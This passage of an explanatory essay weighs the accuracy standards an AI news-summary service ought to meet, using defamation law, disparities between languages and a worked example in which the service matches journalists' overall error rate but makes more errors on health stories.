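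Equal responsibility would still leave many AI errors without a remedy. Tedone notes that a claimant in England and Wales has to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it. Defamation law protects only the person an error describes, so it gives no remedy to a voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong date. These gaps strengthen the case for requiring AI companies to prevent errors.

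### Who is hidden by the average?

An assistant can match people on average and still serve some groups much worse, as the chatbots in the Stanford audit did with questions in Hindi. Stanford HAI therefore wants evaluations to report more than overall accuracy, and the EBU asks AI companies to regularly publish their results for each language and market.

Breaking down the results doesn't remove the disagreement about standards. Suppose journalists make significant errors in 8% of their English summaries and 16% of their Hindi ones, because the Hindi desk has fewer editors. An assistant with the same rates would pass a parity test in both languages. Hindi readers would still get summaries with significant errors twice as often, and someone who wants a fixed standard would object to the journalists' service as well as the assistant's.

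A stricter standard could also hurt those readers. If the Hindi desk closed and the assistant were the only source left, withdrawing it for missing an 8% target would leave them with no source at all. In that case, the lenient view is most persuasive as a temporary measure, because a company that can always point to the lack of an alternative has little reason to improve.

### A summary service that is worse on health

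Suppose a news site publishes 1,000 stories a month, including 100 about health. Its journalists summarize all of them, and an editor is considering an AI service that would do the work instead. In the long run, they make significant errors in the following numbers of summaries:

| | Summaries | Journalists' errors | AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 100 | 8 (8%) | 17 (17%) |
| Everything else | 900 | 72 (8%) | 63 (7%) |
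| Total | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 80 (8%) |

The AI service matches the journalists' overall error rate but makes over twice as many errors on health. The decision depends on the standard and how the editor applies it. In the table below, "better than people" means at most half the journalists' error rate, and the fixed standard allows errors in up to 5% of ordinary summaries and 2% of health summaries.

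| Standard | Use AI for health? | Use AI for everything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity on average | Yes | Yes |
| Parity in each subject | No | Yes |
| Better than people | No | No |
| Less than parity where there is no alternative | No, because journalists already do the work | Yes, because it matches them |
| Fixed standard | No | No |

Parity on average is hard to defend in this case because it gives the same weight to an error about a drug's side effects as to one about a football transfer. If health errors count even slightly more than other errors, the AI service does worse than the journalists overall.

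The AI service fails the fixed standard, but so do the journalists. An editor who applied it only to the AI would keep the journalists' summaries of ordinary stories, which contain more errors than the AI's. To be consistent, the editor would have to improve both or stop publishing summaries. If a second person checked every summary and caught 60% of the errors, the AI's error rate on ordinary stories would drop to 2.8%, which meets the standard. On health stories, the AI's rate would drop to 6.8% and the journalists' to 3.2%, which are both still too high.

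The lenient view gives a different answer if the site wants to launch an edition in a language that none of its staff speak. Suppose the AI service has the same error rates in that language, and readers would otherwise get no summaries. On health, it would produce 83 sound summaries for every 17 with a significant error. Publishing them would do more good than harm if the harm from a flawed summary were less than about 4.9 times the good from a sound one. For other stories, the limit would be about 13 times. An editor could reasonably publish the other summaries but reject the health ones as too risky.

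The editor also needs enough health stories to detect the problem. With only 100 from each side, the 95% interval for the nine-point gap would run from about zero to 18 points, so a single month's test might not show a clear difference, even if it covered all 1,000 stories.

For the original site, the editor doesn't have to choose one writer for everything. If journalists kept the health stories and the AI service took the rest, 71 summaries a month would have significant errors, compared with 80 if either did all the work.
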